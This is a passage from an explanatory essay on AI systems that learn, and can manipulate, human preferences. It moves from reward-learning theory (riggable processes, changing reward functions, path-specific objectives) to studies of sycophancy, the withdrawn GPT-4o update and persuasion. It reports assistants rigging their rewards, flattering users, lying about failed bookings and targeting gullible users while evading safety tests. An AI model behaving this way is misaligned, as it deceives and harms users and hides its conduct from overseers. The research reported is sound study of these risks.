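Now suppose the child knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor". She can choose her reward function by choosing whom to ask, so the process is riggable, and she asks her mother to collect 10 instead of 1. A process is unriggable if the machine can't shift the expected reward function, which is the average of the candidates weighted by the probabilities the machine will end up giving them. The sandwich drone's process was unriggable in this sense because looking for the bicycle left its average probability of "work" at 0.40.

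A process can be unriggable without being uninfluenceable. Suppose that in a third family, each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", whatever the other would say. The child has a 50 per cent chance of hearing "banker" whomever she asks, so the process is unriggable. But she can still influence it, because if her mother would say "banker" and her father "doctor", the right career for her depends on which parent she asks.

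A machine can exploit such gaps without shifting any averages. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides which side a machine will play at chess and rewards it if that side wins. Before the toss, the machine can flip a switch that reverses the reward but not the side it plays. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. The machine flips the switch anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Similarly, a gardening machine might leave the overall chance that Ana wants roses unchanged, but arrange for her to want roses only where they grow easily and nettles everywhere else.

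Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, defined over a large enough set of environments, with the same expected reward function after every complete history, so the same behaviour is best under both. For the third family, they construct such an uninfluenceable process. It assigns 1.5 times the banker function minus 0.5 times the doctor function if both parents would say "banker", and half of each function if they would disagree. A child who hears "banker" from her mother thinks these two cases are equally likely, and their average is the banker function.

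Making a process uninfluenceable takes the choice of goal away from the machine, but it doesn't guarantee that the goal is one anybody had in mind. The construction counts success as a doctor against the child, which no parent who recommended banking meant. Since the chess process is unriggable, losing on purpose is also the best choice under some uninfluenceable process.

Riggable processes have a more striking fault. Return to the child who knows that her parents disagree, and suppose that asking her mother costs 1 point whichever career turns out to be right:

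| | Value by the banker function | Value by the doctor function | Function she adopts | Her final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Ask father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

Asking her father is better by both functions, but she asks her mother because that answer leaves her with a function that is easier to satisfy. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice. They also prove that, for any riggable process, the best policy will make one after some relabelling of the reward functions. A relabelling changes which function each answer selects but preserves weighted averages.

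They tested small programs on a grid with squares for the parents, a pile of money and a stethoscope. Each move lowered the score by 0.1. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the riggable program avoided them. Until it asked, it gave the banker and doctor functions half weight each, so going straight for the money scored 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. By the doctor function, which it was certain to adopt if it asked, it scored −0.1. When the mother was certain to say "banker", another program went to ask her even though it could already predict her answer, and scored 9.5 instead of 9.9.

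The paper's remedy is a variation on Bostrom's sealed envelope. If a machine has to maximise whatever an unsealed envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own instructions. But it can't gain by doing so if its goal is what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched it on, because a note it adds is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there. The same method repairs any learning process by using what the process would have concluded if the machine had followed some default policy.

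For Ana, the goal would be what she would have said if the machine had been off. To pursue it, the machine must estimate a history that never happens, and its designers must define "Ana" and "said" precisely enough to specify the right goal. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that a process people can modify while the machine is running will almost certainly be riggable. Ana can still correct the machine's mistakes about the fixed target, but she can't be allowed to replace the target itself.

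### Bob and the poet

Suppose all the learning is finished, and the machine knows exactly what a person wants now and what she would want after anything it might do. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask what it should then aim at. They use a model called a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, a system acts in a series of steps. Each action leads with some probability to a new state of the world, and a single reward function scores the result. The dynamic version adds the person's state of mind, θ, which changes along with the world:

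P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that action a, taken in world state s when the person is in state of mind θ, leads to s′ and θ′. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ. In assistance games θ stood for fixed values, but here it covers moods and beliefs as well as desires, since existing methods of learning rewards can't reliably separate them. The same person may score the same event differently at different times, and the model doesn't specify which score counts.

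In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, or keeps him one. Doing nothing returns him to his original views. He scores the system's actions like this:

| | System shows conspiracy theories | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his original views | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

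The original Bob wants the system never to show him this material, even if he has become a conspiracy theorist, while the converted Bob wants the system always to show it to him, even if he has gone back to his old views.

Suppose the system adds up the scores Bob gives at the time. Over n steps, doing nothing earns 10n. Showing him conspiracy theories at every step earns −100 at the first step and 100 at each later one, for a total of −100 + 100(n − 1). Doing nothing scores higher over one step (10 to −100) and two steps (20 to 0), but showing him the theories scores higher over three steps (100 to 30) and ten (800 to 100). These totals match the paper's main text, in which showing the theories is best for any horizon longer than two steps. An appendix table in the paper puts the switch one step earlier.

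The result doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem for simple cases in which the system can make one irreversible change to a person's reward function. If the system could earn a higher average score after the change than the best average it could earn without it, then a system that maximises the scores the person gives at the time will make the change, provided it looks far enough ahead. The person's dislike of being changed, however strong, lowers the total score only once, while the gain grows with every step.

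Perhaps Bob should have scored the first exposure much lower, since he could foresee what would follow. If he expects ten steps, he could score it at −1,000. Carroll and colleagues reply that this would be like strategic voting. The converted Bob could raise his own scores to win the vote back, the original Bob could respond, and they would keep adjusting their scores forever.

Holding the original desire fixed gives the right answer for Bob, because the system would then score every exposure at −100 and leave him alone. The paper's second example, adapted from Parfit, shows why this isn't enough. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would make him unhappy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will hate it.

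An assistant that serves Derek's initial desire pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. In the paper, the poet scores each step of his new life at −10. Suppose that the first step is neutral, and that the ambitious Derek scores each later step as a poet at 5 and ordinary life at 0. Over ten steps, the assistant gets 9 × 5 = 45 by his initial desire, while Derek the poet scores the same steps at 9 × −10 = −90. The change in his desires adds nothing to the assistant's score and is only a side effect of his becoming a poet.

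### Whose evaluation counts

Carroll and colleagues begin with a more ordinary case. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. The assistant has to choose which request to follow, and anyone writing a rule for a system that can change people's desires has to make the same kind of choice.

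The paper compares eight rules. To state the five most important, let r(θ, t) be the score that a person in state of mind θ gives to what happens at step t. Her state of mind is θ_0 at the beginning, θ_t at step t, and θ_n after the last of n steps. Where a rule gives a sum, the system maximises the expected value of that sum. In the last row, V(θ, π) is the expected total score that she would give, in state of mind θ, to the system's policy π, its rule for choosing actions.

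| Objective | What the system maximises or requires | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σ_t r(θ_t, t) | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final | Σ_t r(θ_n, t) | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry |
| Initial | Σ_t r(θ_0, t) | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Natural shifts | Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ without the system) × r(θ, t) | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
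| Unanimity | V(θ, π) ≥ V(θ, doing nothing) for every θ the person could reach | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

The results for Bob assume that he starts with his original views and that there are more than two steps.

The real-time objective can recommend something that every version of a person opposes, even though the person living through a moment seems the right judge of it. In an example from the paper's appendix, a person now scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. After the influence, she would score inaction at 25 and further influence at 20, so both versions of her prefer inaction by 5 points. Over three steps, constant inaction earns 15, while two steps of influence followed by one of inaction earn 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system therefore influences her because her later scores are higher, much as the child asked the wrong parent in order to adopt a more generous reward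 function.

A defender of the objective could say that the second version enjoys everything more, like someone who has recovered from depression, and that her life is therefore better. That may be true if the scores measure the same thing at both times, but not if the influence has only taught her to give higher marks. The real-time objective treats the two cases alike. Carroll and colleagues think a system should respect a preference that all versions of a person share.

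The final objective relies on hindsight, which is often better informed, but it is also the easiest to abuse because the system can shape the desires used to judge the outcome. A single exposure converts Bob, who then scores that exposure at 100, compared with 10 for being left alone. For Derek, the best policy under this objective is to keep him at poetry until the last step and then stop encouraging him, presumably so that his ambition returns and he looks back on those years with approval. Carroll and colleagues think that training language models on people's ratings of finished answers roughly follows this objective, which would help explain why the models flatter users.

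The initial objective can keep people as they are. If a therapy chatbot learns what a client wants while he still approves of his unhealthy habits of thought, it will keep encouraging them past the point when he might have begun to doubt them. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his desires, it will keep him one, and if he somehow recovers, it will convert him back. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning his desires every month may not help, because Bob will say each time that he wants more of the same. For Derek, relearning at every step has a different drawback. The assistant would push him into poetry while he was ambitious and let him leave once he hated it. If leaving revived his ambition, the assistant would push him back in.

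The natural-shifts objective, which is close to the counterfactual envelope, avoids some lock-in by using the desires a person would have had at each time without the system. It lets Ana grow out of her love of roses if she would have done so anyway, but it gives the system no reason to help her improve on her natural course. If Bob would have become a conspiracy theorist on his own, the system will eventually supply him with conspiracy theories. The assistant still makes Derek a poet because he would have stayed ambitious if left alone.

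Carroll and colleagues propose the unanimity rule under the name ParetoUD, for "Pareto" and "unambiguous desirability". A policy is allowed only if every version of the person that the system could bring about thinks it at least as good as doing nothing. Among the allowed policies, the system must choose one that it can't improve for one version without making it worse for another. The rule forbids exposing Bob, because the original Bob would be worse off by his own scores. It also forbids pushing Derek into poetry, because the poet would object. Carroll and colleagues mainly criticize the rule for its caution, since in many settings the only allowed policy may be to do nothing.

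The caution can be extreme, because the rule counts the desires of every version of a person that the system could produce, even those it never will. Suppose the gardening machine could make Ana hate roses. This possible Ana would object to planting any, and the rule counts her objection. A machine with more power to change people would therefore have to satisfy more possible versions of them, and might be unable to do even what Ana clearly wants and will keep wanting.

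Another example from the appendix shows a fault in the rule besides excessive caution. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The system can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. By his original standards, his score rises from −1 to 0. The anxious Charlie gives his new life only −5, because he still misses his target and now worries as well. But he would score drinking only one unit even lower, so he too prefers the policy that makes him drink two. Because every version of Charlie prefers this policy, the rule has the system make him anxious. Each version scores the amount of water he drinks, but none scores the change from a calm Charlie to an anxious one. Carroll and colleagues mark this result as hard to assess, which is a bad sign for a rule meant to allow only clearly desirable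 influence.

The three remaining objectives are easy to describe:

- Constrained real-time reward maximises the scores given at the time, but only among policies that leave the person's desires developing exactly as they would have without the system, which in most of the examples means doing nothing.
- Myopic reward counts only the next step, so it can favour misleading headlines that win a click now and lose the reader's trust later.
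- Privileged reward uses a single state of mind that the designer has picked as the correct one, as in Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.

Myopia can also be hard to recognise. Even a recommender system that chooses one video at a time can learn which videos make people keep watching, if it is rewarded for the length of the whole session.

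### Ignoring the effects that pass through desires

Derek's assistant gained nothing when his desires changed, whereas Bob's system earned its score by changing what Bob wanted. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) introduced a way to study this difference using diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. Roughly, a system can have an incentive to control Bob's desires only if a path of arrows runs from its action through his desires to its reward.

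Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose cutting that path in the calculation, though not in the world. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what would be good for it and easy for someone to do harm by manipulating it deliberately. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Let Z be the delicate part, let a be an action the system is considering, and let a₀ be a default action, such as doing nothing. The system scores a by

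E[U(a, Z(a₀))]

Here U is the total reward and Z(a₀) is how the delicate part would have developed after the default action. The system counts all the effects of a on everything else, but calculates them as if a had left people's desires on their default course.

The paper illustrates this with a robot trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path would give 10, but a person is standing on it. An ordinary reward-maximising robot shoves him into the river and takes the short path. The path-specific robot treats his position as delicate. It calculates as if he will stay where he is whatever the robot does, finds that the short path is worth nothing, and takes the long one. If he falls into the river for some other reason, the robot takes the short path, because its calculation now starts from his new position. So the robot can respond to changes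 in the delicate part without having a reason to cause them.

Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier proposals are versions of the same idea. One is to learn a model of a person's preferences, freeze it, and use it to supply the reward. This amounts to calculating as if her desires will stay as they are now. Another estimates how her desires would develop under a trusted policy, which is more accurate if the designers can simulate that development. Over more than one step, ordinary experiments generally can't measure the path-specific effects, so designers have to rely on simulations or further assumptions about causes.

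Another test of the method used a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever the system showed them. When the system got credit for every click, it gradually drew in predictable users and made their tastes more predictable. Path-specific training slowed but did not stop this drift, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations changed users' tastes somewhat, and accurate ones changed them faster because users saw more of what they already liked.

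Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive is safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare such a part to a puzzle box, which comes apart under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face influences from many directions. But they also consider that the content a user finds most interesting might happen to radicalise him. A system could then radicalise him without using his radical views as a means to anything.

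Derek's ambition is unstable in this sense. An assistant that assumes he will always want to be a poet calculates that encouraging him has only benefits. It has no incentive to change his desires by Farquhar and colleagues' standard, but it does by Carroll and colleagues' broader one, which counts an influence incentive whenever every best policy makes a person's desires develop differently from how they would have without the system. The broader definition is better for predicting what will happen to Derek, while the narrower one is better for predicting what a system will try to do, because a system with an incentive in that sense will look for ways around any obstacle.

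### Whether a better objective is possible

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious, and they suggest there may be no straightforward solution. Their examples are deliberately tiny, but one failure is enough to show that an objective doesn't work in every case. The results leave open whether an objective they didn't examine would work.

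A further argument in the paper's appendix covers many more rules. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, but she doesn't want it to. Once she is energised, she is glad of the nudges and wants more of them, even when she is tired. The scores are the same as Bob's. The tired Diana gives a nudge −100 and inaction 10, and the energised Diana gives them 100 and −100. Any rule that depends only on the scores and how actions change them must treat Diana and Bob alike, so a rule that gets Diana to exercise also turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

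This is a good argument if the trainer should nudge Diana and the system should leave Bob alone. Someone who thinks nudging her is paternalistic could accept inaction in both cases. Carroll and colleagues themselves grade inaction as roughly acceptable for Diana, so none of their worked examples clearly shows that caution does harm. They make that case by pointing to tutors and therapy chatbots, which are useful largely because they change people. A pupil who finds algebra pointless might give a low score to every lesson that would lead her to enjoy it, so a tutor that needed the consent of all her possible selves could never start. This convincingly shows that permanent inaction is not a safe default for every kind of system.

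The argument is weaker against rules that can use more information than the scores. The scores leave out that conspiracy theories mislead Bob, whereas exercise gives Diana no false beliefs and she may have hired the trainer to overrule her when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can express wishes about being influenced only indirectly, and that letting people score the changes themselves might help. If Charlie could score becoming anxious, he could veto it.

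Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, sketch a model of this richer kind. It represents a person's beliefs separately from her preferences, and divides the preferences into layers, from passing wants to lasting values. The system tries to improve her well-being, but only in ways that respect limits on how it may change her. One limit is on conflict between the layers. With D_t as a measure of how far they disagree at step t, and γ as a discount that can give later conflict less weight, the system must satisfy

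Σ_t γᵗ × D_t ≤ ε

where ε is the amount of conflict allowed. Another limit is on how dissatisfied she may be with the whole course of events when she looks back on it at the end.

Neither of these limits protects Bob. The second, like the final objective, relies on the judgement of the person the system has produced, and the converted Bob is delighted. He may also have less inner conflict, since fanatics are often single-minded. Protecting him depends on the model's other safeguards. Kanwal and Tran also want people's preferences to rest on sound beliefs and to be protected from manipulation. Requiring sound beliefs would distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, but it does less for Derek, whose assistant may have told him nothing false. The proposal is a framework without experiments, and somebody still has to choose ε and decide what counts as manipulation.

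Kanwal and Tran are too harsh on the unanimity rule when they say that inaction always satisfies it. Inaction always passes the first half of the test, but it fails the second half if all versions of a person would prefer something else, as Charlie's case shows. Their basic criticism is still sound, because a rule that only counts how many versions of a person prefer an option can't distinguish growth from manipulation.

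Designers who want to use people's own wishes about change also need to know which changes have taken place. A person who gives a different answer next week may have changed her mind or may just be inconsistent. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) recommends following the same people over time, because a single round of answers can't show whether or how their preferences change. Such data could help a system avoid mistaking Alice's momentary craving for a lasting change. But if she has thought about it for a month and now wants her assistant to ignore her old request, the data will show that she has changed her mind, and the designers will still have to decide whether the old request should bind her.

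## What systems trained on human approval have done

Developers have been training AI assistants on people's ratings for several years. Whether this training leads a system to change what people want depends largely on when people give the ratings and what they have seen by then.

### What a frozen preference model prevents

In the simplest arrangement, a developer freezes the preference model before the assistant starts training on its scores. No person reads the assistant's answers during training, so the answers can't change anyone's mind. The assistant can earn a higher score for a soup recipe by writing a better one, but not by making people like soup more.

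Freezing the preference model therefore prevents the assistant from raising its reward by changing what people want. The assistant may still find answers that the model scores too highly, such as confident nonsense. This exploits an error in a fixed record of people's preferences without changing the preferences.

People can still affect the scores before the run. A rater has to read an answer to judge it, and an eloquent defence of a false claim may convince her. If it does, she rates it highly and the preference model learns to do the same. Freezing the model then preserves her verdict, much as the final objective scores an influence by the opinions that result from it.

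The scores can also change between training runs, because developers retrain their reward models on new ratings. Suppose that 56 per cent of users prefer answers that agree with them, and that each year an agreeable assistant wins over a tenth of the rest. The next set of ratings will show 60 per cent, and after five years the figure will be 74 per cent. The reward model is frozen during each run, but each new one reflects a change in users' preferences that earlier assistants caused. No single run rewards this drift, since the first year's assistant never receives the second year's scores. However, a developer who keeps the versions that please users most over the years may still select for it.

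The loop can operate within one training run when feedback is live, as with a thumbs-up button whose clicks feed into training. The person who rates an answer is also the person it affects, so an early message can change how she rates a later one.

High ratings alone don't show that a system has changed what its users want. An assistant can earn them without changing a user's desires, by telling her what she already wanted to hear or by making her falsely believe that it has booked her flight. Circularity arises only if the assistant changes what she wants and her new desire then raises its score.

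### Ratings that favour agreement

Researchers use the word "sycophancy" for seeking people's approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with their mistakes. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more if the user said she liked it. They also backed down easily when a user questioned a correct answer, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent.

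Sharma and colleagues studied the human ratings used to train assistants, using 15,000 pairs of answers from comparisons that Anthropic had collected. GPT-4 labelled the pairs for 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs, and a statistical model estimated how each feature affected raters' choices. No feature shifted the chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, but agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive. Truthfulness also helped. In the Bradley-Terry formula, which relates the difference between two answers' scores to the chance that one is preferred, a shift from 50 to 56 per cent corresponds to a gap of only 0.24 points. Training can still turn this small preference into a strong habit, because an assistant that maximises its score will agree with the user whenever nothing else outweighs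 the gain.

Another experiment used 266 common misconceptions to test the preference model with which Anthropic trained Claude 2. The model scored a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception above a correction without an explanation 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the persuasive answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the falsehood higher 45 per cent of the time. Human raters also tended to prefer the explained correction, but they too did so less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

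These raters were judging replies to somebody else's misconception, without internet access, so a rater who chose the false reply wasn't responding to flattery. The reply had probably convinced her. The experiment shows that false answers can win approval, probably by changing raters' beliefs, but it provides no evidence that anyone's desires changed.

Training on such scores had mixed effects. Some kinds of sycophancy increased while Anthropic trained Claude 2 by reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic beforehand, so earlier training must have contributed. When the preference model instead picked the best of up to 32 answers from another model, some kinds of sycophancy decreased. Those kinds were lower still when the conversation given to the preference model began with a user asking for truthful answers, so the preference model could evidently distinguish truth from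 flattery better than its ordinary scores suggested.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) narrows the case against the ratings by comparing preferred and rejected answers in three datasets, including the one Sharma and colleagues used. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Preferring an answer that agrees with a correct claim is not evidence of a preference for flattery. The paper concludes that the pressure to agree varies with the subject, the instructions to raters and whether the user's claim is valid.

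### Training on simulated users

Paid raters usually judge conversations that don't concern them, and the assistant has no information about who they are, whereas ordinary users reveal a good deal about themselves. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when an assistant is trained on users' own reactions. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, talk to simulated users played by language models. They then trained it on which conversations the simulated users had liked or disliked, and repeated the process.

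| Setting | What pleased the simulated user | What the assistant learned | What changed in the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful desire | To encourage violence, theft or drug use | Nothing, since the desire was already there |
| Booking | Not hearing about a failed booking | To lie about the failure, or cast doubt on the trip | A belief, and sometimes a plan |
| Advice | A good experience after a harmful choice | To leave out the risks of that choice | A decision |
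| Politics | Agreement | To agree with even the most extreme views | Nothing |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The advice setting comes closest to full circularity. A simulated user who is unsure whether to try smoking hears little about the risks, decides to smoke, enjoys it and rates the rest of the conversation more highly. But Williams and colleagues wrote the rule that the harmful choice leads to a good experience, and they acknowledge that this is unrealistic. The experiment shows that training can find and use such a path to higher ratings if one exists, but not how often real people's desires provide one.

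In a further experiment, only 2 per cent of the therapy users would reward harmful encouragement. The assistant learned to recognise these gullible users from their descriptions and gave them that encouragement, while behaving well with nearly everyone else. This can win more approval than honesty alone. Suppose that honest advice pleases 80 per cent of ordinary users and 20 per cent of gullible ones, while harmful encouragement pleases 20 per cent of ordinary users and 90 per cent of gullible ones. An assistant that is always honest then pleases 78.8 per cent of all users, and one that always gives harmful encouragement pleases 21.4 per cent. One that gives each group the response it prefers pleases 80.2 per cent, which a developer tracking the average would see as a small improvement.

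Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the harmful behaviour of the assistant that had learned to target the 2 per cent. Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety data, up to three-quarters of the training material. This improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

They also had a second language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to ask questions such as whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. These questions were harder to detect than the lies, and they targeted the user's desire to travel rather than her beliefs about the booking.

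Carroll and colleagues' theorem suggests that a system should gain more from influencing people when it plans further ahead. The experiments don't test this well. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with one or two steps. They also found similar behaviour in larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters.

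### The withdrawn update to ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI used approval from real users to help train an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its ChatGPT assistant. The company released the update on 24 and 25 April, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

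The update included several changes, including better use of a user's history and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. For example, suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the ratings score the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the main signal has 80 per cent of the weight and the ratings have the rest, the honest answer scores higher overall by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. If the main signal's weight falls to 60 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

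Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because its standard evaluations looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it. The user trials measured thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well in them whether or not it deserved the approval. OpenAI's release tests did not include one for sycophancy, which the company has since promised to add.

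The ChatGPT update is good evidence that training on approval can make a widely used assistant flatter people. OpenAI's account includes no measurements of what users wanted before and after the update, so it doesn't show that their desires changed. Earlier versions may have influenced what users approved of, since the ratings came from people who already used ChatGPT, but nobody has shown that.

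In its first response, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed an excessive focus on short-term feedback and planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help when a user soon regrets an angry message that the assistant encouraged her to send, but not when the assistant has changed what satisfies the user, as with Bob, who is delighted with conspiracy theories from then on. Flattery also remained a problem. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects the company's announcements, lists an update of 29 October 2026 to reduce overly flattering language in GPT-6, mainly for people who use ChatGPT on the Free and Go plans or without signing in.

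### Effects on the people who use assistants

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) directly measured how sycophantic AI affects people. Participants consulted either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic assistant about a conflict with another person. Those who used the sycophantic assistant were significantly less willing to take steps to repair the conflict. In two of the paper's studies, they also rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again.

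The experiment comes closer than the rest of this research to showing changed desires. Someone who no longer intends to apologise may want reconciliation less, or she may want it as much as before but now believe that the other person should apologise. In an exploratory analysis, the sycophantic assistant was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which gives some support to the second explanation. The assistant may have changed what participants thought about rather than what they cared about.

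The experiment also measured both parts of the circularity, because the same kind of answer changed people's intentions and won their approval. The researchers didn't train the assistant on the participants' ratings, but a developer who used such ratings as a reward would be training it to give answers that change people's intentions.

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the potential for an assistant to distort a person's view of reality or take over her judgements and decisions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were substantially more common in conversations about personal matters such as relationships.

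In some of these conversations, Claude emphatically agreed with users who believed others were persecuting them. In others, it passed firm moral judgement on people who weren't there, or wrote entire personal messages that users apparently sent word for word. A woman who sends such a message to her sister may be expressing a desire she already had but couldn't put into words, or she may be adopting the assistant's idea of what she should want from her sister. The text of one conversation rarely shows which, so "potential" is an accurate word for what the study measured.

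Users gave higher ratings to conversations with greater disempowerment potential. This doesn't prove that the assistant's conduct caused the approval, since a person in distress may both ask for more direction and be more grateful for it. But training on these ratings would still reward whatever the assistant did in those conversations. Disempowerment potential also became more common over time. This would be expected if assistants were shaping the desires they are trained to satisfy, but it could equally come from more people taking personal problems to Claude.

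### The ability to persuade

Whether a system can change people's minds is a separate question from whether it has an incentive to. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the experts chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could earn bonuses of £1,000.

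The advantage seems to come from how much information the systems can produce quickly. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI that was limited to human writing speed and message length. This supports Yudkowsky's worry about a machine that chooses which facts to tell someone, because a system that can recall far more facts has more to choose from.

The result is about what AI systems can do when their task is to persuade. It doesn't show that training on approval gives them a reason to persuade anyone, and sycophancy mostly works the other way, by moving the assistant's opinions towards the user's. But it makes the advice and booking experiments more worrying. In those experiments a small model had to influence simulated users, whereas a current model that gained from changing a real person's mind would probably be good at it.

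### What developers now write as the target

Developers use more than a preference model to shape an assistant. They also publish descriptions of how it should behave, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI now defines its models' goal simply as whatever people desire.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the values and behaviour the company intends Claude to have, and is central to Claude's training. Claude should attend to a person's immediate desires, the specific outcomes she wants from a conversation, and to the deeper motives behind her request. The constitution calls these motives "final goals", although she need not want them for their own sake. Claude should also consider her long-term well-being and whether she would, on reflection, endorse relying on it. Human desires are an important part of being helpful, but helpfulness is only part of Claude's intended goal. Some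 prohibitions, such as the one on helping to make biological weapons, apply regardless of what anyone wants.

The goal OpenAI sets for its models is closer to human desire. OpenAI published a major revision of its public Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the revision has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to intent is the foundation, and it requires a model to understand what people intend and value rather than follow their words literally. OpenAI's earlier *Model Spec* (2025) already gave the example of a user who asks an assistant to "clean up my desktop" and loses all her files.

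The intentions in question include those of OpenAI and developers as well as users. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) explains that OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within the bounds set by both. This is a chain of command, whereas Russell's first principle gives a machine the single objective of realising human preferences. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published before the October revision, describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously.

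*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a passage from the revised document in which OpenAI warns against both optimising for immediate approval and letting a model privately decide what someone "really" wants. If a user is about to send an angry email that she might regret, the model may point this out and help her think again. But it should leave the choice to her, and not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

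Alice asked her assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food. Under OpenAI's rules, the model should check with her if she later asks for a cake without mentioning the old request, and order it if she says she wants it despite what she said before. Mowshowitz thinks people should be able to bind themselves more firmly than this. Under OpenAI's rule, the latest explicit instruction takes priority, which makes the model easy to correct but offers little protection if the model has influenced that instruction.

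The document's guidance on flattery distinguishes evidence of what a person wants from a guess at what would please her. Infobae reports that the model may adapt its style based on people's feedback and the context. It may also take a particular political perspective if someone asks for one, but it should not assume a person wants this because it thinks she would like to hear it. Mowshowitz reproduces an example in which a user who once called herself a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision, and the model should give her both sides' arguments. He notes that a model designed to get a thumbs-up above all else would respond differently.

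AI systems don't always follow the targets their developers publish. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update, and CNA reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models don't fully reflect the new version of the Spec. The targets also leave much to interpretation. OpenAI and Anthropic both want their models to care about more than what a person asks for, and Anthropic explicitly includes the person's well-being. To follow that instruction, a model needs some view of whether an outcome is good for someone because they want it, or whether they have reason to want it because it is good.

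## Whether things are good because desired or desired because good

In Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, Euthyphro defines the pious as whatever all the gods love. Socrates asks whether the gods love pious things because they are pious, or whether things are pious because the gods love them (10a). Euthyphro chooses the first. Socrates replies that Euthyphro must then give up his definition. If "pious" only meant "loved by the gods", the gods would love pious things because they love them, which gives no reason for their love.

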